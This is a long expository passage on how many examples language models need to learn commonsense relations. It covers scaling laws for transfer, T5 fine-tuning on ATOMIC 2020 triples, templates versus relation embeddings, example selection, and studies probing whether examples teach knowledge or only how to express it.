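Contamination raises both models' scores by about the same amount, so it doesn't explain why larger Llama models score higher. It does make newer models look better compared with Gopher, at least on HellaSwag and PIQA. The estimate for HellaSwag may be too high, because about two thirds of the benchmark's questions come from WikiHow. Chizhov and colleagues found that these questions were easier for every model they tested, and the questions may also be the most likely to appear in training text.

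### How much data is size worth?

A central claim of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is that larger models learn more from a few examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues compared eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On average over 42 benchmarks, scores without examples rose steadily with model size, while scores with examples rose faster. The difference was especially clear on an artificial task in which the model had to remove random symbols from a word. Brown and colleagues warn against treating the average as a rigorous measure, and not all commonsense tests showed the same pattern. With 50 examples, GPT-3 scored 7.5 points higher on WinoGrande than without them, but gained less than 1.5 points on HellaSwag and PIQA.

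For fine-tuning, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the value of pretraining as an amount of data. They pretrained models of many sizes on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code and measured how well they predicted new code. They then worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without pretraining. They call this quantity the effective data transferred, *D_T*, and found that it follows

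*D_T* = *k* × (*D_F*)^α × *N*^β,

where *D_F* is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent words and their positions. For English to Python, *k* is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. The formula applies only when fine-tuning data is scarce.

For a model with 100 million parameters fine-tuned on one million characters of Python, *D_T* is 19,000 × (10^6)^0.18 × (10^8)^0.38, or about 19,000 × 12 × 1,100, which is roughly 250 million characters. Pretraining has therefore made one million characters as useful as about 250 million. A model ten times as large would raise *D_T* by a factor of 2.4. Ten times as much Python would raise it by a factor of only 1.5, and a hundred times as much by 2.3. Under these conditions, a tenfold increase in model size raises *D_T* about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data.

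Hernandez and colleagues also applied the formula to GPT-3. They estimated that 300 characters of examples, about the length of five triples written as sentences, would multiply its effective data by 2.8 compared with a single character. They call this estimate speculative because it extrapolates to a dataset five orders of magnitude smaller than any they tested. It also treats examples in the input as if they were fine-tuning data.

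In the T5 experiment, T5-Small overtook T5-11B, a model 180 times as large, on two of the four metrics when it had ten times as many examples. If the Python exponents held for commonsense triples, it would have needed tens of thousands of times as many. The difference is partly due to the metrics, since Hernandez and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text and Da and colleagues counted shared words. Still, the hundredfold figure is a result about Python and shouldn't be used to decide how many triples to write.

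Pretraining data can matter as much as model size. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the English pretraining text with code in other programming languages, the effective data with almost no fine-tuning rose about tenfold. By their formula, achieving the same increase through size alone would require a model several hundred times as large. The exponent α also fell from 0.18 to 0.096, which means that additional Python made less difference. This suggests that a model pretrained on a lot of text close to the task should need fewer examples, whatever its size.

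There may also be a limit to how far pretraining can replace examples. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) kept the model at 2.8 billion parameters and varied the amount of pretraining. Its formula for the prediction error is

*L* = (*A* × *p*^−α + *G*) × *f*^−β + *E*,

where *p* is the amount of pretraining data, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data and *E* is the error that no amount of data can remove. The exponents are not the ones in the earlier formula. With more and more pretraining, the first term shrinks towards zero but *G*, the "transfer gap", remains. If *G* is large for a task, only more fine-tuning data will help. The paper adds that a different formula might well fit the data better.

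Two studies give further reason to doubt that one rule holds for every task and model. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that tasks differ in how much fine-tuning data they need, and that as few as 8 or 16 examples can help predict the amount. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning. How well pretraining results carried over to the fine-tuned models depended on the ability tested, the benchmark and the model's size. A trend among small models may therefore not continue in larger ones.

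The amount of computation a model does also matters, not only its number of parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested a looped model, which runs some of its layers repeatedly and so does more computation with the same parameters. On school mathematics problems, it did better than an ordinary model with more parameters for any number of examples in the input, though the gap nearly closed with eight examples.

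More parameters seem to help a model retain facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, and the larger one is clearly ahead on tests of knowledge. The developers expected this because a larger model can retain more of its pretraining data. The smaller model still beat the previous best open model on code and mathematical reasoning. A large model could therefore score higher on commonsense relations with three examples because it has retained more facts about nails and walls, even if it needs as many examples as a small model to learn what AtLocation means.

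## How many examples does a relation need, and which ones?

Someone adding a relation often has to use whatever model is available, but can still decide how many triples to write and what to put in them. Da and colleagues trained T5-11B on 3, 30 and 300 triples per relation to see how much extra triples help. The last row of the table gives the model's scores after full training.

| Triples per relation | BLEU-1 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
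|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 21.3 | 18.1 |
| 30 | 31.9 | 18.7 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| 300 | 39.1 | 26.7 | 40.1 | 48.5 |
| Full training set | 48.2 | 34.1 | 50.0 | 66.4 |

With 300 triples per relation, the model trains on about 6,900 triples, or 0.6% of the training set. On every metric, its score rises 62% to 66% of the way from its three-example score to its fully trained score.

When extra triples start to help less depends on the metric. BLEU-1 rises by 7.7 points from 3 to 30 examples and by 7.2 from 30 to 300, although the second step adds ten times as many triples. The other three metrics rise more in the second step than in the first. CIDEr shows the largest difference, gaining 1.7 points in the first step and 28.7 in the second. Beyond 300 examples, returns diminish on all four metrics. The full training set has about 47,000 triples per relation on average, and each tenfold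 increase beyond 300 adds only 28% to 57% of what the step from 30 to 300 added.

Much of the late rise in CIDEr probably comes from the model learning ATOMIC's usual phrases. Overlap scores such as CIDEr therefore can't show how much of the 10.7-point gain in accept rate between three examples and full training comes from the first 30 or 300 examples.

Thirty examples also make the result more predictable. Across the five random training sets, the standard deviation of BLEU-1 fell from 1.7 with three examples to 0.3 with thirty, and that of CIDEr fell from 7.9 to 1.2. For someone who writes one set of triples and trains once, that predictability may matter as much as the higher mean, because they have no other runs to average with. Prior training on other relations also stopped helping at about thirty examples.

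### What a template is worth

All of these runs used a template to express the relation. Da and colleagues also trained the model with relation embeddings. At 30 examples, they tried paraphrased templates and, separately, templates shuffled among the relations, so that xWant might get the phrase for AtLocation.

| Form of the relation | Triples per relation | BLEU-1 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
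| Template | 30 | 31.9 | 18.7 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| Paraphrased template | 30 | 30.5 | 18.3 | 24.5 | 18.4 |
| Shuffled template | 30 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| Embedding | 3 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| Embedding | 30 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 16.7 | 9.7 |
| Embedding | 300 | 25.2 | 18.5 | 26.4 | 26.8 |

Thirty examples with a template do about as well as 300 with an embedding on METEOR and ROUGE-L, better on BLEU-1, and clearly worse on CIDEr. The earlier version of the study reports that templates reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 10 to 100. A factor of 100 fits only the BLEU-1 results, where three examples with a template score 24.2, almost as much as 300 with an embedding.

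With three examples and three epochs, each embedding appears only nine times in training, which gives the model very little information about what AtLocation means. By contrast, the words "you are likely to find" already had meaning for the model before training began.

The shuffled templates test whether any English phrase would work. They scored lower than embeddings on all four metrics, which suggests that templates do more than make the input look like ordinary text. A misleading phrase is apparently worse than a meaningless symbol, perhaps because the model first has to unlearn the phrase's usual meaning.

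The exact wording matters much less. Changing "You are likely to find a nail in" to "You could find a nail in the location", and making similar changes to the other relations, lowered BLEU-1 by 1.4 points, about the same as the variation between runs. Three of the 23 paraphrases seem to reverse the relation; for example, "Something that happens after X is" became "Before X". Either thirty examples were enough to correct the mistake, or three relations were too few to affect the average much.

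Embeddings catch up when given enough examples. The gap in BLEU-1 is still 13.9 points at 300 examples, but in the earlier version it disappears near 3,000. Causes has only 376 triples in all of ATOMIC 2020, so an embedding for a relation that small might never have enough examples to catch up.

### Counting a prompt in examples

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, expressed this kind of advantage as a number of training examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on classification tasks in two ways. One version had a new output layer with random initial parameters. The other used a prompt that turned the question into a sentence with a gap, which the model filled with a word such as "yes" or "no". They trained both versions on increasing amounts of data, from 10 examples up to the full dataset.

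To reach a given accuracy, the version with the new layer usually needs more examples than the version with the prompt. The difference is what the prompt saves at that accuracy. Le Scao and Rush average it over all the accuracies that both versions reach:

advantage = 1 / (*a*₂ − *a*₁) × ∫ [*n*_layer(*a*) − *n*_prompt(*a*)] d*a*,

where *n*(*a*) is the number of examples a version needs for accuracy *a*, and the integral runs from the lowest shared accuracy, *a*₁, to the highest, *a*₂. On a graph, this is the area between the two learning curves divided by the height of the band they share. Suppose the new layer needs 200 examples for 60% and 600 for 70%, while the prompt needs 50 and 250. The prompt saves 150 examples at the bottom of the band and 350 at the top. If the curves are straight lines, the average is 250.

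A prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On COPA, a commonsense test about causes and effects, the estimate was 288 examples, but with a standard deviation of 242. On a task that involves judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the prompt hurt performance as much as losing 424 examples would.

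In a control experiment, Le Scao and Rush replaced answer words like "yes" and "no" with random first names. Like a relation embedding, these names get their meaning only from training. On MNLI, the prompt with names was still worth about 3,350 examples. On CB, a task with only 250 examples, using names reduced the prompt's worth from 90 examples to 12. Meaningful words therefore seem to matter most when there is too little data to learn arbitrary ones, as in the T5 experiment.

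The same comparison shows roughly how many examples a commonsense template saves. With 300 examples, the embedding reaches a METEOR score of 18.5. The template reaches that score with about 29, assuming its score rises linearly between 3 and 30 examples, so it saves about 270 triples per relation. The saving is about 290 on BLEU-1, 260 on ROUGE-L and 200 on CIDEr. Each estimate compares the curves at a single score, and the curves have few points, so the true savings could be quite different. But even the lowest estimate comes to about 4,700 triples over 23 relations, and the templates require writing only 23 short phrases.

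### More heads or more tails?

An annotator with time for six AtLocation triples could cover six things once each or two things three times each:

| Six heads, one tail each | Two heads, three tails each |
|---|---|
| nail, wall | nail, wall |
| wrench, garage | nail, box |
| gambler, casino | nail, construction site |
| bread, pantry | bread, pantry |
| boat, harbor | bread, basket |
| toothbrush, bathroom | bread, bakery |

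In the earlier version of their study, Da and colleagues compared these two strategies on ATOMIC 2020. The model learned more from examples with different heads at every training set size, and the advantage was greatest with the fewest examples. They recommend that annotators write triples about many different heads.

The six-head list shows that AtLocation applies to people as well as objects, and that the answer can be a room, a building or a surface. The other list would fit a relation about where to keep food and hardware just as well. It does show that one head can have several good answers, but this helps less with unseen heads.

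There are two reasons for caution. The researchers chose heads with at least five recorded tails for the several-tails strategy, and these heads may be unusual in other ways, such as being very general. They also counted triples, not working time. If an annotator can list three places for bread in the time it takes to think of one new head and its location, the advantage per hour would be smaller.

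### Should the examples resemble the question?

Fine-tuning uses the same set of examples for every question. When the examples go into the input, a program can choose different ones for each question, and the obvious choice is those most similar to it. For "Where would you find a hammer?", that might be the triple about the wrench.

Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Case-Based Reasoning for Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion*, fine-tuned BART on between 5 and 320 triples in total and used a second network to pick similar triples from the same set to add to the input. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the recorded tail a higher probability.

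| Added to the input | ConceptNet, 40 triples | ATOMIC, 20 triples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.48 | 16.83 |
| Random triples | 9.24 | 14.66 |
| Similar triples | 8.70 | 14.73 |

Similar triples helped more than random ones on ConceptNet, but on ATOMIC any triples helped and similarity made no difference. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because ConceptNet's tails are shorter and more alike, so a similar triple is more likely to contain something close to the right answer. When they tested adding one to four triples, three gave the best perplexity.

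Human raters also preferred the tails from the model with similar triples. On a five-point scale of validity, that model averaged 2.47 against 1.76 for the model without them when both were trained on 20 ConceptNet triples, but only 3.95 against 3.87 with the full training set. A score of 3 means "plausible", so even the better model was poor with 20 triples. These budgets are much smaller than they look beside the T5 experiment, because the 20 triples are shared across all of ConceptNet's relations, which leaves less than one for each.

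For newer models, having examples matters far more than which examples they are, at least on commonsense questions. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) compared ways to choose examples. The table shows the percentage that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got right on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and on GeoQuery, which tests turning geography questions into database queries.

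| Four examples | CommonsenseQA | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.2 | 12.5 |
| Most similar to the question | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| Most similar, from a varied set of 100 | 71.2 | 33.8 |
| Similar to the question but different from each other | 72.6 | 71.1 |

Without examples, the model scored 62.8% on CommonsenseQA. Four random examples added over eight points, and choosing them carefully added at most 1.4 more. For the Gemma and Mistral models in the study, the selection methods differed by less than one point. On GeoQuery, however, whether the model could do the task at all depended on which examples it was given. Xiao and colleagues explain that the model lacks the specialized knowledge GeoQuery requires and has to get it from the examples.

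Adding examples that are too similar to the first can make a model perform worse. In *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) studied relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence and decides whether it expresses a relation such as a person's employer. They started with one human-labeled example of each relation and added four that a program had written or found. With one example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an F1 score of 22.0. Adding four paraphrases of that example lowered the score to 13.5, and adding four sentences on similar topics lowered it to 18.9. Adding a mixture of newly written examples and real sentences with a similar grammatical link raised it to 26.6.

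The paraphrases are like an extreme case of several triples about one head, and they failed even more clearly. But Chakma and colleagues found that the most varied sets weren't the best either, because some of their sentences strayed from the relation's meaning. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did not benefit from any of the added examples. A bad example can also do damage more easily in extraction than in tail writing, since none of the candidate relations applied in about 97% of the test cases.

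Choosing examples by similarity can also fail on other tasks. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that similar examples helped models sort bank customers' questions by topic, but did worse than the least similar examples on mathematics and detective stories. Two problems can look alike but need different methods. In *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), a study of robot control, similar demonstrations did no better than random ones across 19 tasks. Choosing demonstrations by how much they had improved the robot's results raised the success rate by 10.8 points, but measuring that improvement requires extra trials, which are also data.

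For a new commonsense relation, the safest choice is therefore a varied set of triples that all clearly express it. Using a program to find similar triples helps only when there are many to search, and even then the gain will probably be small.

### Hundreds of examples in the input

Input length no longer limits the number of examples much, though in 2021 that limit was an argument for fine-tuning. Chung and colleagues used inputs of up to 131,000 tokens (word pieces), which would fit thousands of triples.

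Commonsense tasks don't seem to benefit much from the extra room. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, gave versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters up to 511 solved examples. The commonsense questions came from eight benchmarks, including PIQA, Social IQa, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Their formula for the score multiplies a term for the computation spent on training by a term for the length of the input,

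1 − exp(−*B* × (*n* / *n_c*)^β),

where *n* is the length in tokens and *B*, *n_c* and β are constants that they fitted separately for each kind of task. (A third term lowers the score when the input is too long for the model.) The length term approaches 1 as the input grows, so each further example adds less. Because the two terms multiply, examples help only as far as the model is able to use them.

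The first few examples brought most of the gain, and Montgomery and colleagues conclude that additional examples helped the models more in arithmetic than in commonsense reasoning. The formula fits commonsense reasoning less well, with an average error of 3.7 percentage points compared with 1.0 for arithmetic. Still, the result agrees with the Gopher experiments, in which 64 examples helped on Social IQa but hardly at all on HellaSwag and PIQA.

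Adding examples affects other kinds of task differently. Chung and colleagues found that classification improved steadily up to 128 examples. On mathematics, where each example included a worked solution, more examples often made ordinary models worse but helped models that write out their reasoning before answering. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, for example, scored 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128. Writing a tail for AtLocation requires little step-by-step reasoning, so classification is probably the closer comparison, although commonsense relations, unlike classification, have no fixed list of answers.

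More recent models have also gained little from very long lists of examples in some tests. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested models on predictions from tables of data. Going from 8 to 512 examples improved OpenAI's o3-mini by about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini by about 4.7%, while a model trained specifically for such inputs improved by over 15%. How well a model uses hundreds of examples may therefore depend on its training as well as on how much input it accepts.

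None of these studies had models write tails for a commonsense relation. For that task, the fine-tuning curve is the best evidence that 300 examples are better than 30, but it was measured with metrics that give higher scores to outputs worded like ATOMIC's.

### What "three examples" leaves out

The figure of three examples per relation counts only the triples used to train T5. In the published version, Da and colleagues also had a validation set, a separate group of labeled examples for comparing hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), and tried five sets of hyperparameters. The validation set was as large as the training set, so counting it doubles the total from 69 triples to 138, or six per relation.

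People also had to write the 23 templates. Four of the study's five authors had helped build ATOMIC 2020, so they already knew the relations well. The examples came from a finished graph, and a random draw from its thousands of AtLocation triples gives a fair picture of the relation. Someone who invents a relation has no such collection, and the first three triples that come to mind may be too similar. Anyone who wants a clean graph will need further human judgements to train a critic, a classifier that filters out bad triples.

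*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) argues that studies should count the examples they use for validation. Many studies of the time learned from a few examples but used a large validation set to choose the prompt or the hyperparameters. The paper calls this "tuned few-shot learning" and argues that it isn't really few-shot, because a researcher who has those extra examples could train on them. The fair comparison is therefore with a method that uses the same total number of examples. In "true" few-shot learning, every choice has to rest on the few examples themselves.

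They tested how much this matters on 41 encyclopedic relations from LAMA, such as a person's place of birth, each with about 12 candidate prompts and five examples. To choose a prompt by cross-validation, they put four examples in the input, measured the probability the model assigned to the fifth answer, and repeated this with each example held out in turn. Across nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, the prompts they chose this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Using up to 40 examples didn't clearly improve the choice.

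Hyperparameters were no easier to choose. Perez and colleagues took ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples, and tested 16 combinations of two settings on the SuperGLUE benchmark. The best combinations averaged 77.2 and a random choice averaged 73.9. Those selected by cross-validation averaged 73.0, slightly worse than random. A preliminary analysis suggested that reliably beating a random choice would take several thousand examples.

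The published T5 study partly answers the objection, because it uses a small validation set and tries only five settings, which left little opportunity to tune the model to the test. If the ADAPET result carries over, the 69 validation triples may hardly have improved the choice of settings, and the accept rate of 75.7% would not be much inflated. The small loss from paraphrasing also makes it unlikely that the result depends on a few carefully tuned phrases. This doesn't contradict the LAMA experiment, where the model's parameters were fixed and so could not adapt to a poor prompt.

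Perez and colleagues recommend including validation examples in the reported number, but "*n* = 3" excludes them. They would also count any example that influenced the method's design, and it is hard to say how many ATOMIC triples did, because the researchers had built the graph themselves. A stricter test would use a relation that is not in ATOMIC 2020. Someone would write six triples and one template for it, train the model once with settings fixed in advance, and only then ask raters to judge the answers.

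## Do the examples teach knowledge, or how to express it?

The 69 triples that turned T5 into a usable knowledge model contain almost no information about the heads in the test, so what T5 knows about those heads must come from pretraining. It is less clear what the examples add.

Da and colleagues favor the interface hypothesis, the view that the model already has the knowledge and a few examples teach it how to express that knowledge as a tail. They also describe a rival explanation, in which pretraining only gives the model a good starting point. The model would have useful information about nails and about walls, but would still have to learn from the examples how AtLocation connects them.

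If the examples teach the model new knowledge, training should work only when they are correct, and an unfamiliar relation should be about as easy to learn as a familiar one. Training should also change the parts of the network that store associations. Under the interface hypothesis, the examples teach the model how to express knowledge it already has. Wrong examples should then do little harm as long as they show what kind of answer to give, and training should barely change the stored associations. Researchers should also be able to find the relation inside the model before any training on triples.

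The 75.7% accept rate fits both explanations, because a good enough starting point could make learning very fast. Da and colleagues therefore looked at which of T5's parameters had changed.

### Which parameters change?

T5 has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the tail. Both are made of layers that contain attention matrices, which control how information moves between words, and a feed-forward network, which then processes the information at each word separately. Earlier research suggested that feed-forward networks work somewhat like a memory, in which certain patterns in the input make certain output words more likely. If so, learning new knowledge should change these networks.

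Da and colleagues compared each parameter matrix before fine-tuning, Θ, with the same matrix afterwards, Θ′. For a matrix with *m* rows and *p* columns, the L1 distance is the average absolute change in an entry:

*d*_L1 = (1 / *mp*) × Σ |Θ′_ij − Θ_ij|.

The angular distance measures how far the rows turn:

*d*_ang = (1 / *m*π) × Σ arccos[ (Θ′_k · Θ_k) / (‖Θ′_k‖ ‖Θ_k‖) ],

where Θ_k is row *k* and the sum runs over all the rows. Dividing by π makes 1 the largest possible value, for rows that end up pointing the opposite way.

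The third measure shows how concentrated the change is. The researchers sorted the entries from the smallest change to the largest and plotted the share of the total change found in the first 10%, 20% and so on. The area under this curve is 0.5 if all entries change equally and approaches 0 if a few entries account for nearly all the change.

A small example shows why one measure isn't enough. Take a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and change it in three ways:

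| Rows after the change | L1 distance | Angular distance | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.025 | 0 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0.1) and (0, 1) | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| (1.025, 0.025) and (0.025, 1.025) | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.5 |

The L1 distance is the same each time because the changes add up to 0.1 over four entries. In the first case, the top row gets longer but keeps its direction, so it responds to the same input as before, only more strongly. In the second, the row turns by about 0.1 radians and starts to respond to the other input as well. The third spreads the change over the whole matrix.

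In T5, fine-tuning changed the decoder more than the encoder, especially the decoder's later layers. The attention key and value matrices changed more than the feed-forward networks, which stayed close to their original state. The L1 distance between the decoder's parameters before and after fine-tuning grew with the number of examples. In larger models, a smaller share of the parameters accounted for most of the change, particularly in the feed-forward networks. Da and colleagues conclude that the model learns how to state commonsense knowledge without needing to modify what it has stored. They also suggest that larger models store knowledge in a less distributed way, which makes it easier to access.

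These results fit the interface hypothesis but are weak evidence for it, partly because the study has no comparison case in which the model clearly learned new facts. Suppose the researchers had also trained T5 on invented facts about invented objects. If the attention matrices had again changed most, the pattern would just be a general effect of fine-tuning T5.

The averages can also hide important changes. The comparison between different numbers of examples uses T5-Large, where a feed-forward matrix has four times as many entries as an attention matrix, so the same total change gives a quarter of the L1 distance. In T5-11B, several early feed-forward matrices have a low L1 distance but a high angular distance. Da and colleagues acknowledge that such a matrix may contain a few dimensions that are critical for the task. When they compared ways of expressing the relation, templates produced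 a marked angular change in a feed-forward matrix in the decoder's second layer, and relation embeddings produced one in the fourth. Both matrices are in the part of the network that is supposed to hold the knowledge and stay unchanged.

Another problem with comparing budgets is that more examples also meant more training. With four triples per update and three epochs, the model got about 50 updates at *n* = 3, about 520 at *n* = 30 and nearly 5,200 at *n* = 300. The parameters could have moved further at *n* = 300 just because training lasted a hundred times longer. The researchers could have separated the effect of more examples from that of longer training by training on three examples per relation for 5,000 updates, or by stopping the larger run after 50.

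### Do wrong examples work too?

In-context learning allows a more direct test, since the model's parameters stay fixed while researchers change the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 solved examples and replaced the correct answers with random ones. In a sentiment task, a glowing review might get the label "negative". They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and 26 datasets, including the commonsense tests CommonsenseQA and COPA.

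Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and by an average of 1.7 points on multiple-choice tasks. Even when every example had a wrong answer, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from correct examples on four multiple-choice datasets, but its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences lowered the scores of several models by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the answer from the question, which is the usual method. The examples seem to have worked mainly by showing what the questions look like and what kind of answer they require.

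For AtLocation, this would mean that the examples help because "wall", "garage" and "casino" are all places, even if the model never uses the fact that the wall goes with the nail. One of GPT-3's errors looks like a failure to learn that the answer should be a place. Given three examples, it gave "hammer" as the location of a nail, which is associated with nails but isn't a place where one would look for them.

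Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that contribute to such results. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and answering with knowledge from pretraining. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the examples. To measure recognition, they gave the models random labels, as Min and colleagues had done. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that a positive review might get a "1" in one test and a "0" in the next, and the models could succeed only by learning from the examples which symbol stood for which label.

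They tested GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. Even the smallest models showed recognition. With eight examples, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored about ten points above chance, but neither more parameters nor more examples improved recognition much. Task learning was weak in small models and improved with more parameters and more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary labels. Task learning improved less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

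Random labels therefore don't always have a small effect. Pan and colleagues point out that most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and that the performance gap between correct and random labels widens in larger models. Large models can apparently both recognize a familiar task and learn from the examples. When the input contains only three examples of a familiar relation, though, the model probably relies mainly on recognition.

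The interface hypothesis does not easily explain GPT-2 XL's results. If models a quarter of its size can recognize a task from a few examples, three AtLocation examples should have been enough for it, but adding them to its input raised its accept rate only from 36.6% to 37.5%. Part of the difference may be that choosing between two labels is easier than writing a tail. But training on the whole graph nearly doubled GPT-2 XL's accept rate. Either the model already had the knowledge but needed a very large number of triples to express it, or it learned a good deal from the graph. The rival explanation is at least as plausible here as the interface hypothesis.

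More recent studies have looked for the two abilities inside the network. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, examined attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Each head adds a vector to the model's internal state, and each possible label has a vector that determines how the state affects that label's score. They associate a head with recognition if its output lies mostly in the space spanned by the label vectors, which raises the labels' scores as a group relative to other words. They associate a head with learning if its output points towards the correct label's vector and away from the others.

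The two kinds of head were largely different. Recognition heads overlapped strongly with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The difference between the two kinds supports the idea that recognition and learning are separate processes, but "learning" has a weaker meaning here than in the study by Pan and colleagues. A head that points towards "positive" for a good review may be using an association from pretraining rather than one learned from the examples.

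The two abilities may even interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they compete more strongly are worse at in-context learning.

A third possibility is that the model copies its answer from the examples. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which copying a nearby example gives one answer and following the rule behind the whole prompt gives another. Of 17 models, about a third preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest preferred the answer that followed the rule. Preferring the rule-based answer was associated with higher accuracy.

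If recognition is the main process, it should work only for relations that pretraining covers. A common theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which

P(task | examples) ∝ P(examples | task) × P(task),

and P(task) depends on how often the task occurs in the pretraining text. If P(task) is zero, no number of examples can raise it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) adds that a model may still be able to do such a task by combining smaller ones that pretraining did cover. Most everyday relations are probably common enough in text for this not to matter, since people often write about where things are and what someone wants.

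Relations that exist only in the prompt seem much harder for models to use. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models new patterns of meaning defined in the prompt. Open models often represented the patterns internally but had trouble using them in simple tasks, and even the best commercial reasoning models could not use them reliably. We would expect this if few-shot success depends heavily on relations the model already has. It also shows that a model can represent something without being able to use it, as the interface hypothesis requires.

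### Finding a relation inside a model

If the examples only tell a model which of its relations to use, it should be possible to deliver that message without them. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, did this by copying part of a model's internal state. They gave GPT-J many prompts with solved examples of one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and recorded the average output of each attention head. They then ran the model on prompts with scrambled answers and put the recorded outputs back one head at a time, to see which heads restored the right answer. Ten heads had the strongest effect. The sum of their average outputs is the task's function vector,

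*v*_task = Σ (average output of head *h* on prompts for the task),

where the sum runs over the ten heads.

Adding this vector to the model's state made it do the task with no examples in the input. Across six tasks, including capitals and past tenses, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using a vector from 100 attention heads, rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a prompt such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

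GPT-J's vectors have only 4,096 numbers, far too few to hold the capitals, past tenses and opposites that the model produces. The vector must therefore start a process already in the network, as the interface hypothesis implies. Todd and colleagues also found that a vector built only from the most likely answer words worked less well than the original, so the examples apparently convey something about the relation as well as the form of the answer. But they tested only questions that the model could already answer with ten examples, and they averaged each vector over many prompts, so the test does not show what a model gets from three examples.

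Later work suggests that models have more than one such signal. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified another set of heads in Llama 3.1 that represent the task through related words and are largely different from the function-vector heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to work only when taken from key positions, such as the colon before an answer. In its experiments with Google's Gemma 3 models, function vectors did not trigger a task at all.

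Function vectors tell the model what to do, but the answer still has to come from somewhere. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for it in the model's representation of the head. By the middle layers of the network, this representation, a vector **s**, contains a lot of information about the thing the head names. The researchers asked whether a simple formula could turn it into the answer:

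**o** ≈ β*W***s** + *b*.

Here **o** is the state from which the model predicts the first word of the tail. Each relation has its own matrix *W* and vector *b*, and β is a scaling factor. To find *W*, they measured how small changes in **s** affect **o** and averaged the result over eight heads. They then applied the formula to new heads and checked how often it gave the same first word as the model.

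They tried 47 relations, including eight commonsense ones, such as the color of a fruit or where someone with a given job works. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model for most heads. It failed for some relations that the model handled well. GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, for example, but the formula matched it less than 6% of the time. Some relations evidently need more complicated processing.

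Where the formula works, two further results support the interface hypothesis. A linear formula fitted to eight pairs of **s** and **o** did worse than the one derived from the network's calculations, so eight examples were too few to learn the relation from scratch this way, but enough to locate it in the model. The derived formula also worked about as well when the input contained only the head, with no examples and no words to express the relation, so the representation already contained the answer.

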